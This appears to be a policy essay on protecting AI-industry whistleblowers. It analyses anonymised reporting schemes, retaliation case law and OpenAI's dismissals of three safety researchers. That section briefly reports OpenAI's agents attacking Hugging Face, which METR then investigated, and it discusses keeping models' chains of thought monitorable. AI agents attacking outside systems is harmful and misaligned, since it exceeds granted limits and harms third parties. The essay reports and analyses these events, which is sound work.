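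Suitable analysts would be harder to find than in aviation. They need to understand the tests well enough to ask good questions, and most people with that knowledge have worked for one of a few companies or might want to. An insider would reasonably worry that the analyst taking her report used to work with her manager. The system should tell her who will read her report and let her exclude people. It should also delete her name as soon as investigators no longer need it, unless she asks the staff to keep it so that she can later prove she reported.

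US aviation regulators are still extending these protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 order meant to encourage voluntary reporting by protecting certain safety information that industry groups share. A reporting system for AI would need similar legal backing, because a company that could demand the intermediary's files could use them to identify who reported.

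### Adding false complaints to the record

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel worked on *garbled reporting*, a method that protects insiders without hiding their names. An organisation asks all its employees the same yes-or-no question, for example whether a manager has pressed them to approve a safety test they thought was unfinished. Before anyone sees the answers, a computer changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes" and leaves every "yes" unchanged. An employee recorded as answering "yes" can therefore say that the computer changed their answer.

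Suppose 100 people answer honestly and 10 have a complaint. The computer changes 20 percent of the other 90 answers, which adds about 18 false complaints. The record then shows 28 people with a complaint, and the chance that any one of them really made it is 10/28, or about 36 percent. Management can still work out how common the problem is. If *g* is the share of "no" answers that the computer changes and *r* is the share of "yes" answers in the final record, the true share is

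(*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

Here that gives (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10, the correct 10 percent.

The method also makes threats less effective. A manager can order his team to answer "no", but he can't punish everyone recorded as answering "yes" without punishing people who obeyed him. If he did so anyway, 18 people with no complaint would suffer along with the 10 who had one. Employees should know about this risk before they take part.

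Randomly changing some answers makes the estimate less precise, especially in small groups. With 100 people, chance typically shifts the estimate by nearly 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 10 percent could easily come out as 5 or 15. With 1,000 people, the typical error falls to about 1.5 points. Changing fewer answers would improve the estimate but protect each complainant less.

Repeating the survey can also undo the protection. If the computer chooses new answers to change each time, someone who always answers "no" is unlikely to be recorded as complaining repeatedly. Someone recorded as complaining in three surveys in a row would have a 93 percent chance of having a real complaint, assuming nobody's true answer had changed. The computer can avoid this by choosing once whose "no" answers to change and keeping that choice for later surveys. Employees would have to trust that nobody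 could read the list of choices or the original answers. That is hard for people who are afraid of their employer, so an outside body should run the survey.

Garbling would not work in the case of the lowered pass mark. If the company asked 500 technical employees whether they had seen anyone change a pass mark after a failed test, and all five who know answered "yes", the computer would add about 99 false complaints to theirs. The formula would correctly give 1 percent on average, but its typical error would be more than 2 percentage points. A company where nobody had seen this would often get the same result, so a regulator could not tell from the survey whether anything had happened.

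Asking for a written account would remove the uncertainty about whether a report was real, but the reporter would lose the protection that garbling gives. A computer can turn a "no" into a "yes", but it cannot write an account that correctly states the old pass mark, the new one and the date of the change. Managers who read those details would know that the report was real and had come from one of five people. Garbling is better suited to finding out whether pressure on safety staff is widespread, and a high rate could justify an investigation even if no individual had asked for one.

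### Holding a report until others match it

An *escrow* is a third party that keeps something until agreed conditions are met. In a reporting escrow, an insider deposits her report, and nobody acts on it until one or more other people report the same thing. It is meant for people who would speak if they were not alone. Each may be waiting for another to go first, and none can safely ask the others.

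The escrow's main drawback is that it never releases some warnings. Suppose each of the five independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting.

| Reports needed before release | Chance that the warning comes out |
|---|---|
| One (no escrow) | 83% |
| Two | 47% |
| Three | 16% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well escrows work, because people should be more willing to report if they know they won't be alone. With a threshold of two, each person's chance of reporting would have to rise from 30 percent to just over 50 percent to restore the original 83 percent. Whether an escrow would encourage frightened employees that much is an open question. The five are also unlikely to decide independently, since a threat from their manager could silence them all.

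Matching makes a report more convincing, because a regulator is less likely to put it down to a grudge when there are two witnesses. It does not make either witness harder to identify. If managers know that the escrow releases nothing until it has two reports, they can infer from a release that at least two of the five have talked. Their average suspicion of each person then rises from 20 to 40 percent. The witnesses may still be safer in practice, because firing two people who tell the same story looks worse than firing one.

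An employer could also use the escrow to search for sources. A loyal manager could submit a false report about the pass mark, and if the escrow notified him of a match, he would know that someone else had reported it. To prevent this, the escrow should verify its users' identities and tell them nothing about matches until an investigator has examined both reports. Because the escrow would then hold names, it needs the same independence and legal protection as any other intermediary.

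The staff also have to decide what counts as the same complaint. Two people may describe the lowered pass mark so differently that software would miss the connection, while a broad category such as "testing problems" would match unrelated grievances. NASA's analysts combine separate reports of one event, but they read each report when it arrives and can send an alert without waiting for a second. For reports about a dangerous AI model, this is better than a strict escrow, which might hold the only warning until after the model is released.

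An insider could instead set her own conditions when she deposits the report. She might ask the escrow to release it once a second person comes forward, or on the day before the planned launch if no one has. She might also let the escrow match her report with similar ones from other companies. Three reports of altered pass marks, each from a different company, could justify an inquiry into the whole industry, which would expose each insider less than an inquiry into her employer alone.

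### When acting on a report reveals its author

Whichever system receives a report, a company can still draw conclusions from what happens next, which is why Richter and Kusner proposed adding randomness to the choice of audits. A simple calculation shows how much randomness it might take. Suppose that in a given quarter one AI company in ten has an insider who reports it. The regulator inspects every company with a report and 2 percent of the others. A company that receives an inspection can then estimate the chance that somebody reported it as

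0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 85 percent.

If the regulator also inspects a third of the companies without a report, the figure falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 25 percent. For the five people who know about the pass mark, average suspicion falls from about 17 percent to 5 percent, assuming that only one of them would have reported. With 30 companies, this protection would require about nine extra inspections a quarter, compared with fewer than one under the first policy. The inspections may be worth doing anyway, since they can find problems that nobody has reported.

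The protection disappears if inspectors behave differently after a report. If they usually begin with security and this time ask for the history of one pass mark, the company will know why they came. They would have to check pass marks at every inspection, in the same order and with the same persistence, which is difficult for people who know what they are looking for. The intermediary could solve this by adding pass marks to the standard checklist without telling the inspectors which company prompted the change.

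If the company is about to release the model, there may be no time for routine inspections, and the intermediary will have to warn the insider that acting now could expose her. She may ask it not to act. Respecting her wishes would leave the public at risk, but overruling her may lead other insiders to stop reporting. The intermediary should decide in advance which dangers are serious enough to justify overriding a reporter's refusal and list them on the reporting form, above the space for the reporter's name.

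## Treating exposure as retaliation

An insider whose name gets out may keep her job and salary and still find that nobody at work will talk to her. The American law protecting employees who report fraud at listed companies forbids an employer to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten or harass them for it, or to discriminate against them "in any other manner". It does not mention revealing their names, but in 2014 a federal appeals court decided that doing so could be retaliation.

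### The email at Halliburton

The Fifth Circuit decided *Halliburton Company v. Administrative Review Board* in 2014. Anthony Menendez joined Halliburton, an energy services company, in March 2005 to monitor accounting issues and train its accountants. He came to believe that the company was recording revenue improperly, and in July he circulated a memorandum saying so in his department. His manager, Mark McCollum, said the memorandum was good but that Menendez was not a "team player". A company study then found nothing wrong. On 5 November Menendez filed a confidential complaint with the SEC.

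On 4 February 2006 he sent the same complaint to Halliburton's board from his work email account, under his own name. The board's audit committee had promised, with some exceptions, to keep such complaints confidential. Four days later the SEC told the company's general counsel, Bert Cornelison, that it was investigating and that Halliburton must preserve certain documents. The SEC did not say who had complained, but Cornelison had seen the internal complaint and guessed it was him.

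Cornelison told McCollum and others to keep the documents because "the SEC has opened an inquiry into the allegations of Mr. Menendez". McCollum forwarded the email the same day to 15 people in Menendez's group, including Menendez. His colleagues now knew that he had reported their work to the authorities, and they began to avoid him. Menendez came to the office only sporadically, asked for paid leave in March, and resigned in October, after the SEC decided not to recommend enforcement action. Halliburton had not dismissed him or cut his pay.

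### What the court decided

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Menendez had to prove that he made a protected report, that Halliburton knew about it, that he suffered an "adverse action", and that the report contributed to that action. Halliburton did not contest the first two points on appeal.

An action is adverse enough if it "well might have dissuaded a reasonable worker" from reporting, a test the Supreme Court had set in a discrimination case. The test depends on how a reasonable employee would react, so it did not matter that Menendez had already complained twice. The court thought colleagues would inevitably shun someone who had reported them. Because their boss told them, they could also take the disclosure as permission to treat Menendez differently. His job depended on working with others, so being shunned could keep him from being promoted.

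Halliburton argued that the whistleblower also had to prove a wrongful motive. An administrative judge had found that the company meant him no harm and that it thought naming him would show it was addressing his concerns. The court held that motive was irrelevant, because he only had to show that his report had played any part in the decision to name him.

Almost nine years after the email, the court also upheld $30,000 in damages for emotional distress and harm to Menendez's reputation. The Act provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", and the judges thought it would be odd to ban threats and harassment without compensating people for distress, the most common result of such treatment.

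The ruling is narrow. It concerns an employer that told employees which colleague had reported them, in a workplace that valued collaboration, after an official investigation had begun. An insider whose employer gave her name to a newspaper would have to argue by analogy. The full court voted only 8–7 against rehearing the case, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Rejects En Banc Rehearing of Halliburton Decision* (2015), and three dissenting judges wrote that under the court's earlier decisions, disclosing a whistleblower's name could not be retaliation on its own.

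Employers' lawyers had a more practical complaint, with the law firm Proskauer (2014) warning that the decision created risks even for employers acting in good faith. A company that must preserve documents has to tell its staff which ones to keep, and a lawyer writing that notice in a hurry can easily include too much. Still, Halliburton could have listed the documents without saying whose allegations had prompted the inquiry. That might not have protected Menendez, since his department had already seen his memorandum, but Halliburton would not have confirmed his colleagues' suspicions.

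### TerraCom's public statements

Australia's first penalty under its corporate whistleblower provisions concerned public attacks on an insider whose name was already known. TerraCom, a listed company with a coal mine in Queensland, dismissed its commercial manager, Justin Williams, in August 2019, five weeks after he started. The day he was dismissed, he told the chief executive and finance chief that the laboratory that tested TerraCom's coal was changing results in the company's favour without proper justification.

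The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v TerraCom Ltd (No 3)* (2025) records that the accounting firm PwC then investigated for TerraCom's lawyers and found inconsistencies like those Williams had described. PwC could not determine the reason for them, and it did not conclude that his allegations were unfounded.

Between 24 February and 3 April 2020, TerraCom nevertheless published two stock exchange announcements and an open letter in two newspapers. The company described his allegations as unfounded and claimed that an independent investigation had found no evidence of wrongdoing. In the letter, it also said he had asked for A$5 million, a figure from a confidential mediation. Before the letter appeared, the stock exchange refused to release a proposed announcement, partly because it considered the language "emotive, intemperate or defamatory".

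In 2025 TerraCom admitted that the tone and content of these statements had humiliated Williams and damaged his reputation, and that it had published them partly because it believed he might have made a protected disclosure. The court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$7.5 million, about 30 percent of the maximum, and A$1 million towards ASIC's costs. There was no evidence that TerraCom had intended the harm. ASIC (2025) said that companies which harm whistleblowers "even unintentionally" may discourage others from coming forward.

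The TerraCom case does not establish that naming an insider is unlawful in itself. Williams had already sued the company's directors and officers, and a newspaper reported his claims on the day of the first announcement. The harm came from how TerraCom portrayed him, whereas at Halliburton it came from an accurate email. TerraCom also settled, so the judge did not have to decide the disputed question of where legitimate self-defence ends.

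A listed company does need to answer serious allegations about its products. TerraCom could have said that it disputed the claims and that its investigation had found inconsistencies it could not explain. Investors would have learned more from that than from Williams's demands for money.

### Proving what the employer knew

Halliburton's email proved that the company thought Menendez had gone to the SEC. An insider who has kept her identity well hidden has no such evidence if her employer suspects her and quietly selects her for redundancy. To sue, she may also have to admit in court that she was the source, which would confirm her employer's suspicion.

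Australian law reduces both problems by covering an employer that "believes or suspects" that someone made, may have made or could make a protected disclosure. The Federal Court of Australia's *Reiche v Neometals Ltd* (2026) confirms that the law applies even if nobody made a disclosure. An insider can therefore argue that her employer punished her on suspicion, without saying whether the suspicion was right. Wrongly suspected colleagues have the same protection. Once she points to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that the employer harmed her, the employer has to disprove the rest of her claim.

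Christian Reiche, head of recycling at the mining technology company Neometals, had all these advantages and still lost. On 9 July 2024 he gave the company's general counsel a letter labelled as a protected disclosure, and the general counsel passed it to the finance chief. The finance chief asked the personnel manager for advice about a hypothetical whistleblower, without naming anyone. By late July she suspected that the whistleblower was Reiche, although she was wrong about what he had disclosed.

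On 21 August the board approved a restructuring that abolished Reiche's job, and on 4 September Neometals dismissed him. The trial judge accepted that the directors had not seen the letter when they voted, and that the finance chief and personnel manager had decided to recommend his redundancy before either knew of or suspected the letter. The chief executive did know about the letter when he made the dismissal immediate, but the judge accepted that he had other reasons for doing so. The appeal court upheld the result.

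The secrecy that protects an insider within a company can therefore also help the company defeat her claim. This is fair if the people who decided did not know she was the insider. But a manager who knows her name could give respectable reasons for making her redundant and let an uninformed board approve it. Courts should examine everyone who influenced the decision, as the trial judge did by considering why the finance chief and personnel manager had recommended the redundancy.

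*Reiche* also leaves employers a defence that could seriously weaken protection for safety dissenters. An employer escapes liability if it proves that it neither believed nor suspected that the insider had reasonable grounds for her report, even if she did have them. Managers who reject a researcher's forecast often do think it is baseless. A better rule would depend on whether her grounds were objectively reasonable.

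An insider may be able to use the employer's own search to show that it suspected her, for example by citing the interview questions or the names in a log audit. A pattern of dismissals can also help. Suppose a department of 200 lays off 20 people, and four of the 200 had objected to a product launch. If the objections played no part, there is still about a 35 percent chance that at least one of the four loses her job, so one dismissal doesn't show retaliation. The chance that three or more lose their jobs is about 0.3 percent. If the employer replies that the objectors all worked on a project it was closing, it should have to produce the plans for the closure.

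### Burdens, deadlines and penalties

Employers can reasonably object that it is hard to prove the absence of a motive. Neometals had to call evidence from its directors and executives at an eight-day trial. But a company with dated records of its reasons can meet the burden. Neometals won partly because its personnel manager had circulated a restructuring plan early on the day Reiche delivered his letter.

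*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a presumption of retaliation, modelled on a California law, that lasts 90 days after a protected disclosure. Japan's similar presumption lasts a year. Neometals dismissed Reiche 57 days after his letter, so the proposed presumption would have covered him, though the company's evidence would probably have rebutted it. Halliburton exposed Menendez four days after his complaint to the board but 95 days after his complaint to the SEC. If he had complained only to the SEC, the exposure would have fallen five days outside the 90-day period.

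For a secret disclosure, the period should start when the employer first learns of it or begins looking for its source. After a leak to the press, the publication date is a reasonable substitute. Some staff who expect to lose their jobs might file a complaint to gain protection, so the employer must be able to rebut the presumption with evidence of plans it made beforehand.

An early injunction, a court order made before the full trial, could help where damages come too late. Gitau and colleagues want a court to be able to keep an insider in her job once a labour official finds reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. An injunction could also stop an employer from naming her to a wider audience or attacking her again, though colleagues who had already learned her name would still know it. TerraCom's open letter appeared 17 days after its first announcement, which would have been enough time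 to ask for an order.

Employers would object that such an order censors them before anyone has proved wrongdoing, and in the United States it would face a serious constitutional challenge. The order should let the company dispute the allegations but bar it from identifying or describing the person who made them. The insider must also be able to apply under a pseudonym, or the application would expose her.

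Fixed penalties would help when harm is hard to price. In Menendez's case, the administrative judge proposed $1,000, or $30,000 if the reviewing board found that inadequate. A minimum sum payable for any unjustified exposure would spare an insider having to prove how distressed she was. The money should go to the insider, unlike TerraCom's penalty, which went to the government.

A fixed sum would treat a carelessly forwarded email like a deliberate smear. A modest minimum with a higher penalty for deliberate exposure would avoid this. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines for retaliation of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $200 million, which few courts would impose for one email. Employers also need a defence for disclosures they could not avoid. In *Halliburton*, the reviewing board asked whether legitimate business reasons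 "mandated" naming Menendez. That is the right question, because an employer can have a good reason to send an email without needing to name the whistleblower in it.

### When the briefer is unnamed

Menendez knew who had exposed him, and TerraCom published its statements openly. But someone who gives a reporter an insider's name on background may leave no visible trace, and the reporter will usually refuse to identify that source.

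The insider may not need to know who briefed the press about her. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to a listed company and to its officers, employees, contractors and agents, so its wording could cover an outside public relations firm. If she can show that the briefer was acting for the company, she has a case against the company. In Australia, an article that quoted her confidential performance review might suggest a reasonable possibility that the company was responsible. The company would then have to prove that it was not, perhaps by showing how many other people had seen the review.

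An employee may also give the insider's name to a reporter out of a private grudge, and employers would fairly object to paying for a disclosure they had forbidden. Employers should still be liable for disclosures by executives, press staff and anyone who learned the name by handling the insider's report, because they chose those people and gave them access. Anyone else who exposes her should be personally liable.

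Personal liability is difficult to establish even when the statements are public. The TerraCom judgment traced the company's breach to senior management, including the chief executive and finance chief. ASIC had also sued four current and former officers under different provisions, for allegedly misleading the stock exchange and failing to take proper care. The court dismissed that case, according to ASIC's *Proceedings dismissed against current and former TerraCom officers* (2025).

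Records of press contacts would make an unnamed briefing easier to trace. For each conversation, an organisation's authorised speakers should note the date, the reporter, the subject, the terms and who approved it, and keep any prepared answers. In the Kelly case, drafts of prepared answers helped Lord Hutton trace the decision to confirm Kelly's name without asking a reporter to reveal a source.

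A log entry proves that a conversation took place, but usually not what was said. Reporters call companies for comment on most stories, so a call the day before publication is weak evidence by itself. It becomes stronger if the executive rarely speaks to reporters, or if the article contains a detail that only he and two others knew. A missing entry proves little because someone with something to hide can use a private phone. A court would therefore still need to question officials under oath.

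Companies will say that these logs burden ordinary press work and reveal commercial secrets, but a court can let an insider's lawyers see only the entries that concern her. The greater danger is to other insiders, because a company that made all its staff record their contacts with journalists would have a list of suspects for the next leak. The duty to keep logs should therefore apply only to people who speak for the organisation.

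## How OpenAI searched for leakers and dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed researchers after leak investigations in 2024 and again in 2026. Both times, reporters identified the researchers with help from anonymous sources.

### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on the team that studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, in the technology publication The Information, first reported the dismissals, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

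Aschenbrenner says that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to its board. The newsletter thezvi, which finds his claim credible, adds that OpenAI told him explicitly which action it fired him for.

Aschenbrenner was already easy to pick out as a possible critic of management. When the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed. Anyone with the letter and a staff list could identify those who had not signed, though nothing shows that OpenAI's investigators did so. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that the later inquiry into Altman's conduct gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

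### A chatbot for tracing leaks

In February 2026 The Information reported, based on a single unnamed source, that OpenAI's security staff had built a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to AIWI, staff gave the model a published article, and it compared the text with Slack messages, emails and internal documents to find out who had access to the leaked information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency about the tool, and legal scholars asked whether it complied with California labour law.

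A tool like this can show who had access to information but not who leaked it. Suppose an article contains three internal facts, each known to 60 of a company's 2,000 employees. If knowing one fact didn't make an employee more likely to know the others, the expected number who knew all three would be only 2,000 × 0.03³, or about 0.05, so anyone who did would look guilty. But some employees see far more than others, and a safety researcher who reviews many projects may know all three facts. If the reporter got each fact from a different person, that researcher may have leaked nothing.

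The tool also makes searching for a leaker easier. An investigator who once had to interview dozens of people about an article could check every article on the day it appeared. Employees who write at length about a controversial subject would presumably appear in the results most often.

### From a news article to three phones

Most public information about the 2026 investigation comes from a Wall Street Journal account, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The investigation began with a dispute over *chains of thought*, the working notes that many AI models write before they answer. People can read these notes to check what a model is trying to do. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve this ability, and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI.

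In the summer of 2026, some employees at AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with two dozen OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and several colleagues then wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

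Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt as OpenAI's technical contact for an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had let METR investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property.

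On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too warned of a race to build models that nobody could monitor. The three researchers were also speaking publicly then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes Balesni's post of 10 September, in which he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

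Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Security investigators called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni's account in the Hindustan Times, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read his Signal conversations with the researchers. The investigators found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

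### How the names came out

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. The first version of its story named nobody, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), but an updated version named all three, citing anonymous sources. Bloomberg also published the names, while TechCrunch said it had not confirmed them. OpenAI told reporters it had "parted ways with three individuals" for mishandling sensitive information but did not identify them.

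The public record does not show who gave the names to the press. It may have been someone at OpenAI, with or without permission, or a colleague or friend who wanted the researchers' side heard. The three did not immediately respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

An attentive reader may have been able to work out the names. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reproduces a 1 October post on X saying that news of the same three departures had already appeared there. If three safety researchers leave a company in the same week and a newspaper then reports that it dismissed three researchers, the report could refer to hardly anyone else.

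OpenAI was right not to name them, but its statement accused people whom readers could soon identify. It later said that it generally kept employment matters private. If it had said only that on 1 October, it would have accused nobody, but it would also have left the Journal's allegation unanswered. The most damaging detail in the first story, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group, came from "people familiar with the matter", not from OpenAI's statement.

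*OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'*, a BBC report republished by KBC in Kenya, makes another unattributed claim. It says the BBC "understands" that the three did not lose their jobs for raising safety concerns. OpenAI openly said the same, but readers cannot tell whether a reporter had checked the claim or was repeating what somebody at the company had said. When a company's motive is in dispute, reporters should attribute its explanation to the company.

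### The two accounts

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had not been the source of The Information's article. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they were responding partly to different versions of events circulating among OpenAI's staff.

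OpenAI replied the next day, this time using their first names. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which research leaders wrote that the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it.

The table compares the two sides' public statements on the main points.

| Subject | The three researchers | OpenAI |
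|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They violated clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| Contact with outside evaluators | Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says it told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations | It has not linked the dismissals to METR, and many of its researchers work with such organisations |
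| Signal | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening it repeatedly. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| The real reason | Korbak and Balesni believe it was their work on safety | It found a pattern of misconduct, and raising safety concerns played no part |

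The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A researcher could have discussed work on an app that his employer did not allow without ever revealing a company secret. "Sensitive information" may also cover more than "confidential information". Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the letter quoted by the Associated Press, but he and OpenAI may have disagreed about which details were sensitive.

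The accounts conflict on METR. Korbak wrote in a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that his communication with METR was the only reason OpenAI gave him for his dismissal. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Fortune's questions. Perhaps the manager in the meeting explained the reason badly, Korbak misunderstood, or OpenAI changed its explanation. A written notice of dismissal would have settled this.

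Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before. OpenAI first accused the three of violating policies on "accessing and handling" information, but its spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with Wang's access. OpenAI might object to what she opened or did afterwards, but it has not said so publicly.

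Nothing in the public record shows that any of the three was the source of The Information's article. They deny it, and so does Greenblatt, who told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. OpenAI began its investigation after a leak to the press but, as far as outsiders can tell, dismissed the three for something else. Its published reasons concern how they handled information and do not accuse them of speaking to The Information.

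### Why the suspects were critics

All three dismissed researchers had recently criticised OpenAI or the AI industry in public. This could be evidence that OpenAI chose them for that reason, but its strength depends on how the investigators drew up their list.

Wang and 1,385 other people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at leading AI companies. If a tenth of OpenAI's staff were critics and the company dismissed three people at random, the chance that all three would be critics is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. But suppose investigators looked only at ten employees who dealt regularly with outside safety researchers, and eight of them were critics. The chance that three people picked at random from the ten would all be critics is (8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8), or about 47 percent.

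People who worry about AI are more likely to take safety jobs, to know outside safety researchers and to post about the dangers. OpenAI could therefore have dismissed three critics without setting out to target critics. The same overlap exposes dissenters to any leak investigation in their field, even a fair one. The article about Astra concerned the ability to monitor models, and Balesni and Korbak had been arguing about that inside the company for months. A search of internal messages on the subject would probably have turned up both men whether or not they had spoken to anyone outside.

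The investigators also seem to have inferred the source of the leak through an intermediary. If they are 60 percent sure that an outsider spoke to a reporter, and 50 percent sure that a particular employee gave the outsider the information, they should be only 30 percent sure that the leak began with that employee. If they start treating the first guess as fact, they can easily become too suspicious of the employee.

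OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and even Anthropic, which has promised METR employee-like access, tells its staff not to share model architectures because they might leak. Outsiders cannot judge whether the search met the test for a legitimate investigation, because OpenAI has not published who approved it, how the company chose the people to question, or whether anyone who had argued with the three researchers took part.

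### Personal phones and deleted messages

An employee who unlocks her personal phone for her employer may reveal messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a reporter about an unrelated subject. Even the list of recent chats could identify her as a source. She can refuse, but if she is already under suspicion, she will expect the refusal to count against her.

The request to see the chats with Greenblatt was narrower than a general search, if investigators kept to it. It would be safer for the employee's own lawyer to find the conversation and copy only the parts about the suspected leak. The employer would have to trust the lawyer not to leave anything out, or ask a court or an independent examiner to check.

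Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak if many innocent people use them. Suppose there are 20 equally likely suspects, and the leaker certainly uses disappearing messages. If half of the innocent suspects also use them, the chance that a given user is the leaker is 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 10 percent. If only one in twenty innocent suspects does, the chance is 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 51 percent. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley, which would put the true figure closer to 10 percent.

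OpenAI can still object to the setting because Korbak and Greenblatt were working on an inquiry into a serious security failure, and a company needs records of what its staff tell outside investigators. Deleting messages also hurts an innocent employee, who can no longer prove what he wrote. Work conversations with an evaluator should therefore take place on a channel where both sides keep the messages. But an employer that wants this has to say so beforehand and provide another channel for employees who want to tell the evaluator something about their managers.

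### Dismissal without written reasons

None of the three received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni invites OpenAI to write to them directly if it has specific concerns. He predicts that it will not, because he considers its stated reasons a pretext.

Employers may have respectable reasons not to publicize why they dismissed someone, such as protecting the person's reputation, avoiding repeating a secret or preparing for a lawsuit. They could still tell the employee privately what she did wrong. The 2024 case suggests a less respectable reason for withholding details, which is to leave critics with nothing specific to refute. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done, and thezvi observes that this made the company look worse and may have influenced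 how it handled the later dismissals.

On the day of dismissal, the employer should have to give the employee a dated letter identifying the document or message concerned, its recipient and the rule allegedly broken. The letter can refer to a secret document by title or date without repeating its contents. It should not name whoever reported the employee, since a colleague who raised a genuine security concern deserves confidentiality too. If the case went to court, the employer would find it hard to replace the reasons in the letter with better ones.

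A dismissed employee might publish only the parts of the letter that help her. The company could then publish the rest, and the public would learn more than it has from OpenAI's statements so far.

### Unclear rules on talking to evaluators

That summer, Greenblatt campaigned for a policy on model design, publicly called for an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and then worked on that inquiry as METR's contractor. OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss the policy with Greenblatt, and had authorised Korbak to help with the inquiry. If either man discussed both subjects with Greenblatt in one Signal chat, it would be hard to tell which messages OpenAI had authorised.

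In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Such a rule would have to state which subjects are forbidden, which channels employees may use and who can answer questions about doubtful cases. Managers should record each permission in writing, including whether it covers informal conversations. OpenAI insists that its existing policies were clear. They may have been clear about secrets in general but unclear about how they applied to an evaluator the company had invited in.

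Requiring permission for every conversation would remove the doubt but expose insiders in another way. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story from November 2026, reports that one of OpenAI's new evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. An employee who wanted to warn the evaluator would then have to let her employer know she had been in touch.

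### Fear among colleagues

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He and the other two dismissed researchers are interested parties, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. According to thezvi, people still at the company had not commented on the dismissals. They may be frightened, or they may know more than outsiders and think OpenAI was right.

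Some fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. An employee who hears only that three colleagues mishandled information cannot tell which of their actions to avoid. She can stop using Signal in case that was the problem, but if she thinks it may have been talking too much to METR, the safest course is to stop talking to METR, even about things she is allowed to discuss. OpenAI promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but staff cannot easily rely on this while they do not know why it did not forgive these three.

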